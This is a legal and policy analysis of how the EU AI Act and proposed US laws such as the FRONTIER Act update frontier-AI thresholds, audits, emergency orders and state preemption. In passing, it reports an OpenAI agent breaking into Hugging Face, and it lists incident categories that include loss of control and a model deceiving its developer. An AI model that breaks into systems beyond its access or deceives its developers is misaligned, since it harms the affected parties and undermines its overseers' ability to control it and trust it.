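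The legislators left the 10^25 threshold, the duties of general-purpose providers and Article 112 unchanged. This doesn't show that they thought the threshold was correct, since the Commission could already change it without them. But in the eight months they spent amending the Act, they did nothing to make the Commission decide whether to change it.

An article in Verfassungsblog (2026) makes a fair criticism of the result. It argues that the ban is a good rule that closes a real gap, but that moving a deadline doesn't solve the underlying problem. It says legislators should have treated the rest of the Act as they treated the ban, by identifying a specific problem and fixing it.

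### Whether the review led to the ban

The dates suggest that the Act's review mechanism did not work as planned, even though the Commission's review and the new ban dealt with the same gap within a few months of each other.

| Date | Annual review | Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Commission collects most of its evidence | |
| August 2025 | Review falls due | |
| 19 November 2025 | | Commission proposes the Omnibus without a ban |
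| December 2025 to January 2026 | | Grok scandal |
| February 2026 | | Governments discuss Spain's proposed ban |
| 10 to 13 March 2026 | Commission letter confirming the gap becomes public | Council adds the ban to its position |
| 7 May 2026 | | Parliament and Council agree on the ban |
| 20 May 2026 | Commission publishes the review | |
| 27 July 2026 | | Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 December 2026 | | Ban begins to apply |

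Negotiators agreed on the ban 13 days before the review was published, so the published review can't have caused it. The Omnibus mentions in its recitals that Article 5 is subject to annual review, but it doesn't cite the review's findings. It attributes the ban to technological and social developments, including the widespread use of systems that generate such images.

The work behind the review may still have helped a little. In a letter to Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of Parliament, the Commission confirmed that the Act's existing bans didn't cover sexual deepfakes. This probably made the new ban harder to oppose, since opponents could no longer argue that the Act already covered the problem. The Next Web gave the letter too much credit when it reported on 11 March that it had supplied the political impetus for the ban. Spain had proposed the ban weeks before, and the Council had added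 it to its position the previous day. The officials preparing the review may well have provided the legal analysis in the letter, though there is no direct evidence that they did.

Public anger about Grok was clearly the main cause of the ban, but legislators also needed a bill they could add it to, and the Omnibus happened to be under negotiation. If the scandal had broken a year later, the Commission would have had to propose a separate law, or legislators would have had to find another suitable bill.

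The delay probably did harm. The incidents that revealed the gap had all happened by May 2025, seven months before the Grok scandal. If the Commission had finished on time, it could have flagged the gap in August 2025 and put a ban in its own proposal that November. No ban could have become law in time to stop the abuse in January, but the legislators would have started earlier and might have set an earlier date than December 2026.

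The first review found a real problem in data from before the scandal, but it came too late to be of much use. A yearly review of the general-purpose chapter might have the same strengths and weaknesses. It would probably show that the threshold was out of date, but the Commission would still have to publish the review on time and then act.

### What the GDPR's reports suggest

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has a longer record of scheduled reviews. It has applied since May 2018 and requires the Commission to evaluate it every four years and propose amendments if necessary. The first report, due in May 2020, came out a month late, and the second, due in May 2024, came out two months late.

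The Commission didn't propose changes to the GDPR with either report. Its 2020 report found that national authorities were struggling to work together on cross-border cases. The Commission proposed a separate law to improve this cooperation in 2023, and the legislators adopted it in late 2025. The report led to a useful change, but it took more than five years.

The Commission proposed amending the GDPR twice in 2025, first to reduce record-keeping for smaller companies and then, in November, to make broader changes, including to the definition of personal data. Both proposals were part of the same simplification drive as the AI Omnibus. They came after the second report but well before the next one, due in 2028, so the Commission's political priorities seem to have determined the timing more than the review schedule did.

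If the AI Act's 2029 evaluation followed the GDPR's pattern, it would come out that autumn with no proposal attached, and a separate law based on its findings might arrive around 2034. That pattern comes from only two reports, though, and privacy law needs updating less often than rules based on the size of AI models.

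## Updating mechanisms in the proposed US federal laws

Congress has not passed a federal frontier AI law, so none of the updating mechanisms in the US proposals has been used. Some of them would require officials to review key rules every year or two. By comparison, the first scheduled EU evaluation broad enough to cover the 10^25 threshold is due in August 2029, with later ones every four years.

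The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed proposal. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It is a stand-alone bill drawn from their broader Great American AI Act draft, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU threshold. A developer's duties also depend on its revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous three years, and each tier has the duties of the tiers above it in this table:

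| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; get a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to assess whether its precautions are adequate |

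### Minimum standards for safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Section 3(b) gives a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, 180 days from enactment to issue minimum requirements for these frameworks. The Under Secretary must then review the requirements at least once a year and update them as "necessary or appropriate".

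An update can make the requirements stricter or looser, as long as they still address the topics that the bill lists, such as cybersecurity, incident response and decisions about whether to release a model. For each update, the agency has to publish a proposal, take public comments and explain its final decision, as is usual for federal regulations. Congress can overturn a regulation only by passing a resolution that the president signs or by overriding a veto.

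The Under Secretary doesn't have to publish the annual review, so outsiders might not find out whether it took place. This weakens the review as an updating mechanism.

The bill also has a drafting gap. According to U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, developers' frameworks must conform to the minimum requirements. But section 4, which creates the duty to publish a framework, never mentions those requirements, and the fines are for violating section 4. A court would probably infer that developers have to follow the regulations, since issuing them would otherwise have little point, but a company could argue that section 4 doesn't require it to comply with an update.

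If the Under Secretary missed the 180-day deadline, large developers would still have to publish frameworks a year after enactment, but the frameworks would only have to cover the items listed in the bill itself. A cursory document might then be enough, as it is in California. The Under Secretary could easily miss the deadline. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary, and Bullock noted in July that the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns.

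### A threshold that can only rise

Section 3(f) lets the Under Secretary increase, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. At least once every two years, the Under Secretary must review the thresholds, decide whether an increase is warranted, and publish the decision with its reasons. An increase takes effect at least 180 days after publication of the final regulation. If the Under Secretary does nothing, the thresholds stay the same.

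This one-way power doesn't fit the criterion for setting the thresholds. The Under Secretary "shall" set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the others. The factors to consider include inflation, training costs, more efficient hardware and better algorithms. Inflation justifies raising the money thresholds, but better algorithms often justify lowering the compute threshold.

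Suppose the Under Secretary found in 2029 that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. Under the criterion, the threshold should then be 3 × 10^25 or less. But the Under Secretary could only leave it at 10^26 and publish a finding that no increase was warranted. Congress would have to pass a law to lower it.

The sponsors' summary doesn't explain why the bill lets an official raise the thresholds but not lower them. One likely reason is to assure smaller companies that an official can't bring them under the law later. Ripon Advance quoted one of the sponsors, Scott Franklin, as saying that the bill targets only a handful of companies. One could also reasonably argue that Congress should decide whether to regulate more companies. But the bill gives Congress little help with that decision, because the published review has to cover only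 whether to raise the thresholds.

An increase in the compute threshold might be hard to reverse. If the Under Secretary raised it to 10^27 and later wanted to lower it to 3 × 10^26, the bill would arguably allow the change, because it permits an increase in the threshold "specified in" its definitions, which is 10^26. Agencies can also usually repeal their own regulations. A company would argue that the change is a decrease from the threshold in force. The Under Secretary probably has the better argument, but a sentence in the bill stating whether a raised threshold can be lowered would settle the question.

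The two-year schedule is also slow. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the first review would be due by July 2029. If public comments and a final decision then took six months, an increase based on that review would apply from about July 2030, after the 180-day wait. At recent growth rates, the largest training runs would by then be 64 to 125 times as large as at enactment. The Under Secretary could act sooner but wouldn't have to.

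A developer enters a higher tier only if it exceeds both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A start-up that spent $12 billion in three years but earned only $40 million would therefore stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a framework. The Under Secretary couldn't lower the revenue threshold to include it, and the bill provides no way to move an individual developer or model into a higher tier.

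### Verifiers who must keep their methods current

The bill would require very large developers to hire a licensed verifier, called an independent verification organization. To get a licence, an organization must submit a plan that sets out its benchmarks and methods and explains how it will keep them up to date as the technology and the companies change. The Under Secretary may grant the licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate.

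The Under Secretary must revoke a licence after finding that new technology has made the verifier's methods obsolete. Expert panels can advise on this.

Verifiers judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Because the bill states this standard in general terms, verifiers whose approved plan allows it can replace a benchmark that has become too easy without waiting for a new regulation. They must report at least every six months, and also within seven days of determining that new information or capabilities have invalidated an earlier finding. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time.

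This may be the best updating mechanism in the bill, since tests go out of date faster than almost anything else in AI regulation. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence after finding its methods obsolete, but the bill sets no schedule for checking them, so the mechanism depends on the Under Secretary paying attention. The Under Secretary might also hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three organizations had one, because developers could be left without a verifier. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would have to report every year on how many verifiers there were and whether they could meet demand.

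Verifiers also have mixed incentives. Bullock expects that under the Illinois law, where companies choose and pay their auditors, auditors will compete to be the least troublesome. Federal licensing is supposed to prevent this. But the FRONTIER Act would also make licensed verifiers immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they have assessed. A verifier that missed a danger because it used old tests could lose its licence, but it would owe damages only if its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

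Developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the first suitable licence, so the duty would never begin if the Under Secretary never licensed one. The yearly compliance audit would continue, but it checks whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is adequate.

### Emergency orders that expire

Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development or use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order expires after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it by making a new finding based on the current facts.

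An episode in June 2026, which Bullock describes, probably influenced section 8 of the FRONTIER Act. The Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from public use. Bullock argued that Congress should replace such improvised measures with a proper legal framework. The Act would make section 8 the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

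An order also covers new models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs, unless it provides otherwise. The sponsors were evidently aware of distillation, but their definition of a frontier model doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model from which another is distilled. The Secretary therefore can't use section 8 against a distilled model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP unless the larger model is already under an order. Even then, the order binds only the larger model's developer, the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone knowingly working with them.

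### Permanent preemption in three areas

Section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure of how developers assess and reduce catastrophic risks;
- outside audits and verification related to those risks;
- incident reports to government bodies.

States may still apply general laws, regulate companies and people who use AI systems, protect minors, and set rules for their own AI purchases. They could probably also require developers to be able to shut down their models, since that isn't one of the three areas, as long as they didn't require an outside auditor to certify that ability. The sponsors' summary names the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as the section's targets.

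Section 9 has no expiry date, so the states could not act in these areas until Congress changed the law, even if the Under Secretary carried out none of the reviews in the bill.

The word "new" could cause a good deal of litigation, because California could argue that its existing law isn't new and that section 9 blocks only later additions. The sponsors clearly meant to displace existing laws too, and the ban on enforcing laws as well as adopting them supports this. But they included "new" when they could have written just "any substantive obligations".

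The timing also favours developers. Section 9 would apply from the day of enactment, while the federal duties to publish a framework and get an audit would start a year later. If section 9 covers existing laws, large developers would have no state or federal duty to publish a framework during that year.

The Under Secretary also can't expand the list of incidents that developers must report, but can ask for more information about each incident. The list has four kinds of critical safety incident: unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Section 9 would stop states from adding a fifth. The fixed list might be only a limited problem, because the bill doesn't define "loss of control" and an official could read it broadly.

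### What happens to developers released by a higher threshold

If the Under Secretary raised the compute threshold to 10^27 FLOP, a company whose largest model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP would no longer have any federal duties under the bill. Whether states could then regulate the company would depend on how a court read section 9.

**The narrow reading** relies on the bill's definition of catastrophic risk as a risk from a *frontier developer's* work on a *frontier model*. After the increase, the company would be neither a frontier developer nor the owner of a frontier model, so no risk from its model would count as catastrophic under the bill, however dangerous the model was. Section 9 blocks state rules on disclosure and audits only where they concern catastrophic risks, so California could require the company to publish a framework. The sponsors' summary supports this reading because it describes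 preemption as matching the functions the federal law takes over.

**The broad reading** relies on the wording of section 9, which refers throughout to "an AI model", with no minimum size, and defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns one. If Congress had wanted section 9 to cover only frontier models, it could have used that term, as it does in the rest of the bill.

For disclosure and audits, the narrow reading seems stronger, since courts normally apply a law's definitions wherever the defined term appears. That reading is harder to support for incident reporting. Section 9 covers reports of safety or security incidents involving "an AI model", including the failure of a safety measure, and reports of events that bear on the potential for "catastrophic harm", a term the bill doesn't define or tie to frontier models. Apart from the word "frontier" in the heading, little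 in that paragraph limits it to models above the threshold. A court could easily conclude that states may not require the released company to report incidents, even though the federal government no longer does.

Raising the money thresholds has a different effect. If the spending threshold for very large developers rose from $10 billion to $20 billion, a company that had spent $15 billion would no longer need a verifier. But its model would still be above 10^26 FLOP, so its risks would still legally count as catastrophic and states could not require a verifier instead. The table shows the likely result of each kind of increase for developers released from federal duties.

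| State rule for the released developer | Compute threshold rises | Money thresholds rise |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Probably allowed | Blocked |
| Get an independent audit | Probably allowed | Blocked |
| Report incidents | Probably blocked, with no federal duty | Blocked, but the federal duty continues |

The same gap would exist from the first day for developers above 10^26 FLOP that are too small for the higher tiers, because they would have no federal duty to publish a framework and states couldn't impose one. The simplest fix would be for section 9 to block a state rule only when the developer has a corresponding federal duty. Whenever a threshold rose, states would then automatically regain the power to regulate the companies it exempted.

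### The Great American AI Act draft and its three-year clause

The June draft would preempt many more state laws, but only for three years. It would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. States could still enforce laws of general application and rules about what happens after a model's release. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the draft with state laws, gives no such time limit for the federal duties. If Congress did nothing for three years, the states would therefore get their powers back while the federal rules stayed in force.

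The draft would also require the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, to recommend every year from January 2028 whether key definitions need updating. If the draft became law on 1 July 2027, Congress would have three sets of recommendations by the time preemption ended in July 2030.

The director could presumably recommend a lower threshold as well as a higher one, but could not impose either. The FRONTIER Act replaced these recommendations with a power for the Under Secretary to raise the thresholds directly. This removed the provision under which officials were most likely to tell Congress that a threshold was too high.

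The draft's sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan, argued that policy for a technology as transformative as AI would last only if both parties wrote it, and they presented the draft as the start of a national conversation. Its three-year preemption period is shorter than those proposed earlier. In 2025, supporters of preemption proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with almost nothing at the federal level to replace them, and later offered five years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

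A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and the House Democrats' AI commission said that it fell short of "the enormity of the moment". Bullock finds the commission's complaint somewhat misguided because no rival bill did more. Bullock's own objection is that the preemption clause is too broad.

The draft defines development to include training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Bullock expects courts to judge a state law by its practical effect rather than its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same logic, the draft might block a state law about chatbots for children if companies could comply only by retraining their models.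 Bullock also thinks the draft would almost certainly block parts of a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

The FRONTIER Act addresses much of this criticism. It replaces broad preemption with something close to the one-to-one exchange that Bullock asked for, and it protects state laws on minors. But it drops the expiry date. Bullock's fear that a 2026 framework could last indefinitely therefore applies more to the FRONTIER Act than to the draft, at least in the three areas that section 9 covers.

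An expiry date on preemption matters mainly because it decides who has to get a new law through Congress. If preemption is permanent, people who want to update the federal rules need a majority in both chambers, while their opponents only have to block them. If it expires, the companies that want it to continue have to persuade Congress to renew it, and might have to accept better federal rules in return. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so it makes sense to put the burden of passing a new federal law on the companies.

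The drawback of an expiry date is that developers would not know in 2029 whether they would face one set of rules or several in 2030. Congress might also renew the clause at the last minute without reviewing the rest of the law. Even so, combining the narrow wording of section 9 with a three- or five-year expiry date would be better than either proposed version.

### California's yearly review of definitions

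California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions that decide which models and developers the law covers. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department can recommend a higher or lower threshold, but only the state legislature can change it. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the yearly recommendations in the federal draft as similar.

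Under the FRONTIER Act, the department could still make recommendations, because advice to a legislature imposes nothing on developers. However, the Act would limit how the legislature could act on them. California couldn't add disclosure duties for models above 10^26 FLOP. But if courts adopted the narrow reading of section 9, California could lower its own threshold, for example to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and require frameworks and audits for capable models that the Under Secretary has no power to regulate. The state review would then be more useful than the federal one for efficient models.

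If "new" obligations meant only those adopted after the federal law, California could keep enforcing SB 53 as it stood but couldn't add to the duties it imposes on frontier developers in the three areas. This might be the worst outcome for keeping the rules current, because the old duties would stay in force while the yearly recommendations for frontier models would mostly have no effect.

Under the Great American AI Act draft, California could not enforce SB 53 for three years. Preemption doesn't repeal a state law, so the state could presumably resume enforcement afterwards. If the department kept preparing recommendations in the meantime, the legislature would have up-to-date ones to act on.

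New York's law has another kind of updating mechanism, which gives the state's Department of Financial Services some power to write regulations. Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise California software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could. Section 9 would block new regulations of this kind as well as new laws.

### Anthropic's proposals

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed legislation that goes further than either House text. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) describes political institutions as very slow. Anthropic published its own legislative proposal at about the same time. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's proposal would keep existing state rules unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as the proposal itself.

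That condition would stop Congress from initially replacing state laws with a weaker federal law, but it wouldn't by itself keep the federal law rigorous in later years. Anthropic also proposed civil penalties that grow with a company's worldwide revenue, whereas most fines in the FRONTIER Act are capped at $1 million per violation per day.

In November, Amodei outlined further legislation in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading labs, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

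The waiting period could stay current more easily than a compute threshold. If "much stronger" means stronger than a developer's previous models, the rule would keep applying as models improved, without anyone changing a number. But someone would have to choose tests to measure the difference, and those tests would go out of date. Evaluators inside the labs could also alert the government to new risks long before a two-year review. How well these measures would work depends on how legislators wrote them. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture".

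### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Use of its updating mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced in the House; not enacted | None |
| Great American AI Act draft | Discussion draft, partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act | None |
| Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models | Not enacted | None |
| Anthropic's June proposal and Amodei's November outline | Published proposals, not laws | None |
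| California's SB 53 | State law in force | First recommendations due by 1 January 2027 |

The FRONTIER Act made little visible progress after July. As of 9 September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed only the bill's introduction and its referral to two House committees. In August, after the OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, called for a committee session in September to add language on containing AI models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

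On 16 September, U.S. Representative Lori Trahan and fellow Democrat Don Beyer urged House leaders to act immediately (Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). A day later, Saxena reported that none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it before then and it becomes law. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the new House, where Democrats will have a majority.

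The next version of the leading House bill may be quite different. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on 29 November that the bill was being rewritten to protect stronger state rules. In a document dated 19 November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force.

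This would remove most of the problems with section 9. California could add a new kind of incident to its reporting rules, or regulate a developer that a higher federal threshold had exempted. The FRONTIER Act's increase-only power would also matter less, because a state could set a lower threshold. But somebody would have to decide whether a state law was "more protective", which is easy if the state requires incident reports within 24 hours instead of 72, but harder if it requires fewer audits but stricter ones.

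Industry groups still want a single set of rules. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes the campaign by CCIA, which also complained about the EU's compute threshold. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate were still arguing over preemption at a panel at the start of December.

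## The two systems compared on four test cases

The table below shows who may update the rules, in which direction, by when, and what happens if nobody acts. Only the AI Act is in force. The FRONTIER Act and the Great American AI Act draft are proposals.

| Question | AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may act? | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | An Under Secretary of Commerce | The Commerce Department for the details of duties, Congress for the thresholds |
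| In which direction? | Either | Thresholds only up, framework requirements either way | Either |
| By when? | No date for the threshold | Threshold review every two years, framework review every year | Recommendations to Congress every year from January 2028 |
| If nobody acts? | The rules stay | The rules and preemption stay | Duties, audits and preemption all end after three years |

In the U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the transparency duties, the audits, and the Commerce Department's power to write transparency regulations all end on the same day as preemption unless Congress renews them. The Future of Privacy Forum mentions a time limit only for the preemption clause, which wrongly suggests that the federal duties would continue after the states got their powers back. If Congress did nothing, the country would return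 to roughly its present position, with state laws and no federal ones. Companies would therefore want renewal to keep uniform rules, and safety advocates would want it to keep the licensed auditors.

### Dozens of ordinary models pass the threshold

The EU already has this problem. The Commission can solve it by raising the threshold, which would take seven to ten months, but it has no deadline for starting. Until the threshold is raised, each provider can ask to have its own model exempted, but has to carry out the upper-tier duties while it waits.

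The FRONTIER Act might have the same problem from the start. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first model above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI's list had 33 such models a little over two years later. Grok-3 passed 10^26 in early 2025. If the pattern repeats, dozens of models will be above 10^26 by mid-2027, which is about the earliest a reintroduced bill could plausibly become law.

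An outdated threshold would do less harm in the US, though, because most of the bill's duties also depend on money. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, needs about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, which costs about $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. A small company could train a model of that size and stay far below the $1 billion in spending that triggers the heavier duties. Its only duties would be to publish a report on each new model and to report critical safety incidents. In the EU, a provider above the threshold has all the upper-tier duties, however little it earns.

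The Under Secretary would have to decide at least every two years whether to raise the threshold. That is slow, but the AI Act requires less of the Commission. Under the Great American AI Act draft, only Congress could raise the threshold. However, the draft exempts developers with annual revenue of $50 million or less from all its frontier duties, and those duties would lapse by the time the threshold was three years old.

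The FRONTIER Act therefore handles this case best, mainly because of its money thresholds. The Commission could match it with its existing power but hasn't so far.

### A dangerous model below every threshold

Suppose a developer distils a leading language model into a smaller one that can still give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. Training the small model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 30% of the EU threshold and 3% of the American one.

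Article 51 of the AI Act, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the Commission designate the model, whatever its training compute, if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. But the Commission could miss the model, because the developer doesn't have to notify anyone. If the dangerous model were a narrow biology tool instead of a language model, the Commission might have no power over it under this chapter.

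The FRONTIER Act barely covers this case. The Under Secretary can't lower the threshold. In the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce can cover a model this small only if somebody distilled it after an order against the large model, so a copy distilled a month before that order would not be covered.

The bill would also stop officials from repeating the improvised export controls of June 2026 against a frontier model, but they could still use export controls against the small model. As a side effect, the small model's developer would have fewer safeguards against arbitrary treatment than OpenAI or Anthropic.

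States might fill the gap under the FRONTIER Act. If its preemption clause is read narrowly, California could require a safety framework and an audit for this model. The Great American AI Act draft would block such requirements for three years. It bars state laws that specifically regulate the development of "any" AI model, although its own duties start at 10^26. California could still regulate how a company offers the model to the public, but on Bullock's reading it probably couldn't impose rules that companies could meet only by retraining the model.

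The EU clearly does better here, provided that somebody notices the model.

### A waiting period before a model helps build its successor

Amodei's outline would require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would restrict what a company does inside its own laboratory, possibly months before it releases anything.

In the EU this would take a new law, because the Commission can't add to the upper-tier duties by delegated act. The new law would also have to widen the Act's scope, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Under Recital 97, the duties for models also shouldn't apply to purely internal uses that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A company that used an unreleased model only to write code for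 its successor would have a good argument that the Act didn't apply. The Commission could put a waiting period into the Code of Practice, but companies could refuse to sign it.

The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers internal use. It contains no general waiting period, but an emergency order can restrict internal use for up to 45 days and a final order can then add 90, so the Secretary could impose a pause of about the length Amodei has in mind. The Secretary would first have to determine that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and each order applies to one developer.

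The Under Secretary might be able to require, by regulation, at least 60 days of testing before a developer decides whether to use a model internally. The bill requires minimum standards for safety frameworks, and a framework must explain how the developer makes that decision. The Great American AI Act draft offers a slightly better basis for such a rule. It lets the Commerce Department regulate "thresholds, methodologies, and other considerations" for managing catastrophic risk, and it requires frameworks to address risks from internal use. In both cases, the developer would object that Congress had authorised rules about documents, not a two-month ban on using its own software.

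*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) strengthens that objection. In that case, the Supreme Court overruled the 1984 *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. Courts must now decide for themselves what the law means, and they may consider the agency's view but don't have to accept it.

The Court recognised that Congress can still let an agency define a term, fill in details, or regulate under flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A court then checks whether the agency stayed within the limits Congress set and gave good reasons. The FRONTIER Act's threshold power should survive this test easily, because it tells the Under Secretary to set each threshold at the level that he or she "determines is best calculated" to cover dangerous models. The power to update framework requirements as "necessary or appropriate"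 also looks likely to survive. A waiting period is much riskier, because a court would first ask whether a pause is a requirement "for frontier AI frameworks" at all. The Supreme Court also expects clear authorisation from Congress for regulations of great economic and political importance, as it held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), and a rule delaying the leading companies' research could well be one.

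Bullock raises a similar doubt about the draft's audits. An auditor can tell a developer to improve its precautions, but the draft doesn't clearly oblige the developer to do so. The agency might be able to create that obligation by regulation, but Bullock would much prefer an explicit power because courts have become so sceptical of broad readings.

The FRONTIER Act only partly fixes this. Very large developers have to describe what they will do about a verifier's recommendations, and the Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". The words "corrective action" could let the Under Secretary force a developer to follow the recommendations. But they appear in a list of rules about verifiers, next to the loss of verifiers' licences, so a court might decide that they apply only to verifiers. The agency would probably have won that argument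 under *Chevron*, but the outcome is hard to predict after *Loper Bright*.

EU courts have always decided questions of law for themselves, as *Loper Bright* now requires US courts to do. But they usually give the Commission wide discretion on complex technical assessments, such as what counts as the state of the art. In both systems, then, officials can change a number fairly safely if the law tells them to, but they take a much bigger legal risk if they try to derive a new duty from general wording.

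States again have more room to regulate under the FRONTIER Act than under the draft. California could probably adopt a waiting period under the Act, because a waiting period isn't disclosure, an audit or an incident report. The draft would block it because the rule would regulate development.

### The regulator does nothing

The old thresholds and duties would stay in force under all three, but for only three years under the Great American AI Act draft. People who want regulators to act might go to court.

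**In the EU**, the remedy is an action for failure to act under Article 265 TFEU. Member states and EU institutions such as Parliament and the Council can bring one. Companies and campaign groups can sue only if the missing act would concern them directly and, in most cases, individually, which few could show for a general compute threshold. The claimant must first formally call on the Commission to act. If the Commission doesn't define its position within two months, the claimant has another two months to sue.

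Sweden's case over hormone-disrupting chemicals is the best example. These actions are "comparatively rare", according to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2015). Sweden won 17 months after it sued. The Council of the European Union's *Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission* (2016) records that the Council intervened on Sweden's side, and Parliament did too, according to Greens/EFA's *Court decision on endocrine disrupters* (2015). The Commission pointed out that its draft criteria had been criticised in 2013 for their science and their effect on the internal market. In a passage quoted by the Food Packaging Forum, the General Court considered this irrelevant because the Commission still had to meet the legal deadline.

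Sweden won because the duty was "clear, precise and unconditional". The duty to change the compute threshold isn't, since it applies only "when necessary". France or Germany, which both want a higher threshold, could still sue, but they would have to persuade the court that a change had become so obviously necessary that the Commission had no choice. The JRC study would help them, but the Commission could answer that experts disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold.

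Even a strong case would be slow. If France called on the Commission to act in January 2027, sued in April, and the case took as long as Sweden's, the judgment would come in September 2028. The Commission would then need at least seven months to adopt a delegated act and complete the objection period. If recent growth continued, the largest training runs in spring 2029 would be about 20 to 40 times as large as in January 2027. The Commission would also still have to choose the new number, since the judgment wouldn't specify one. In the chemicals case, the criteria came almost four years after the deadline.

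**In the US**, the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to compel agency action "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The Supreme Court limited this remedy in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). Environmental groups wanted a federal agency to do more to keep off-road vehicles out of possible wilderness areas in Utah. The law required the agency to preserve the areas' suitability as wilderness but let it choose how. The Court unanimously refused to intervene, holding that judges can compel only a discrete action that the law requires and cannot supervise how well an agency pursues a broad goal.

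As an example of a duty that judges can enforce, the Court cited a telecommunications law that required an agency to issue regulations within six months. A court could order the agency to issue them promptly but couldn't dictate their content. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline for framework requirements is almost exactly this kind of duty.

Here is how the main duties would probably fare in court:

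| Duty or power | Date | Could a court enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Commission: limit high-risk requirements that overlap with product-safety laws | 2 August 2027 | Yes, as in the Swedish case |
| Commission: change the 10^25 threshold | "When necessary" | Only if the claimant proves that a change is necessary |
| Under Secretary: issue framework requirements | 180 days after enactment | Yes, but not their content |
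| Under Secretary: publish a decision on the thresholds | Every two years | Yes, but not the outcome |
| Under Secretary: raise a threshold | None ("may") | No, though a court could review the reasons for a refusal |

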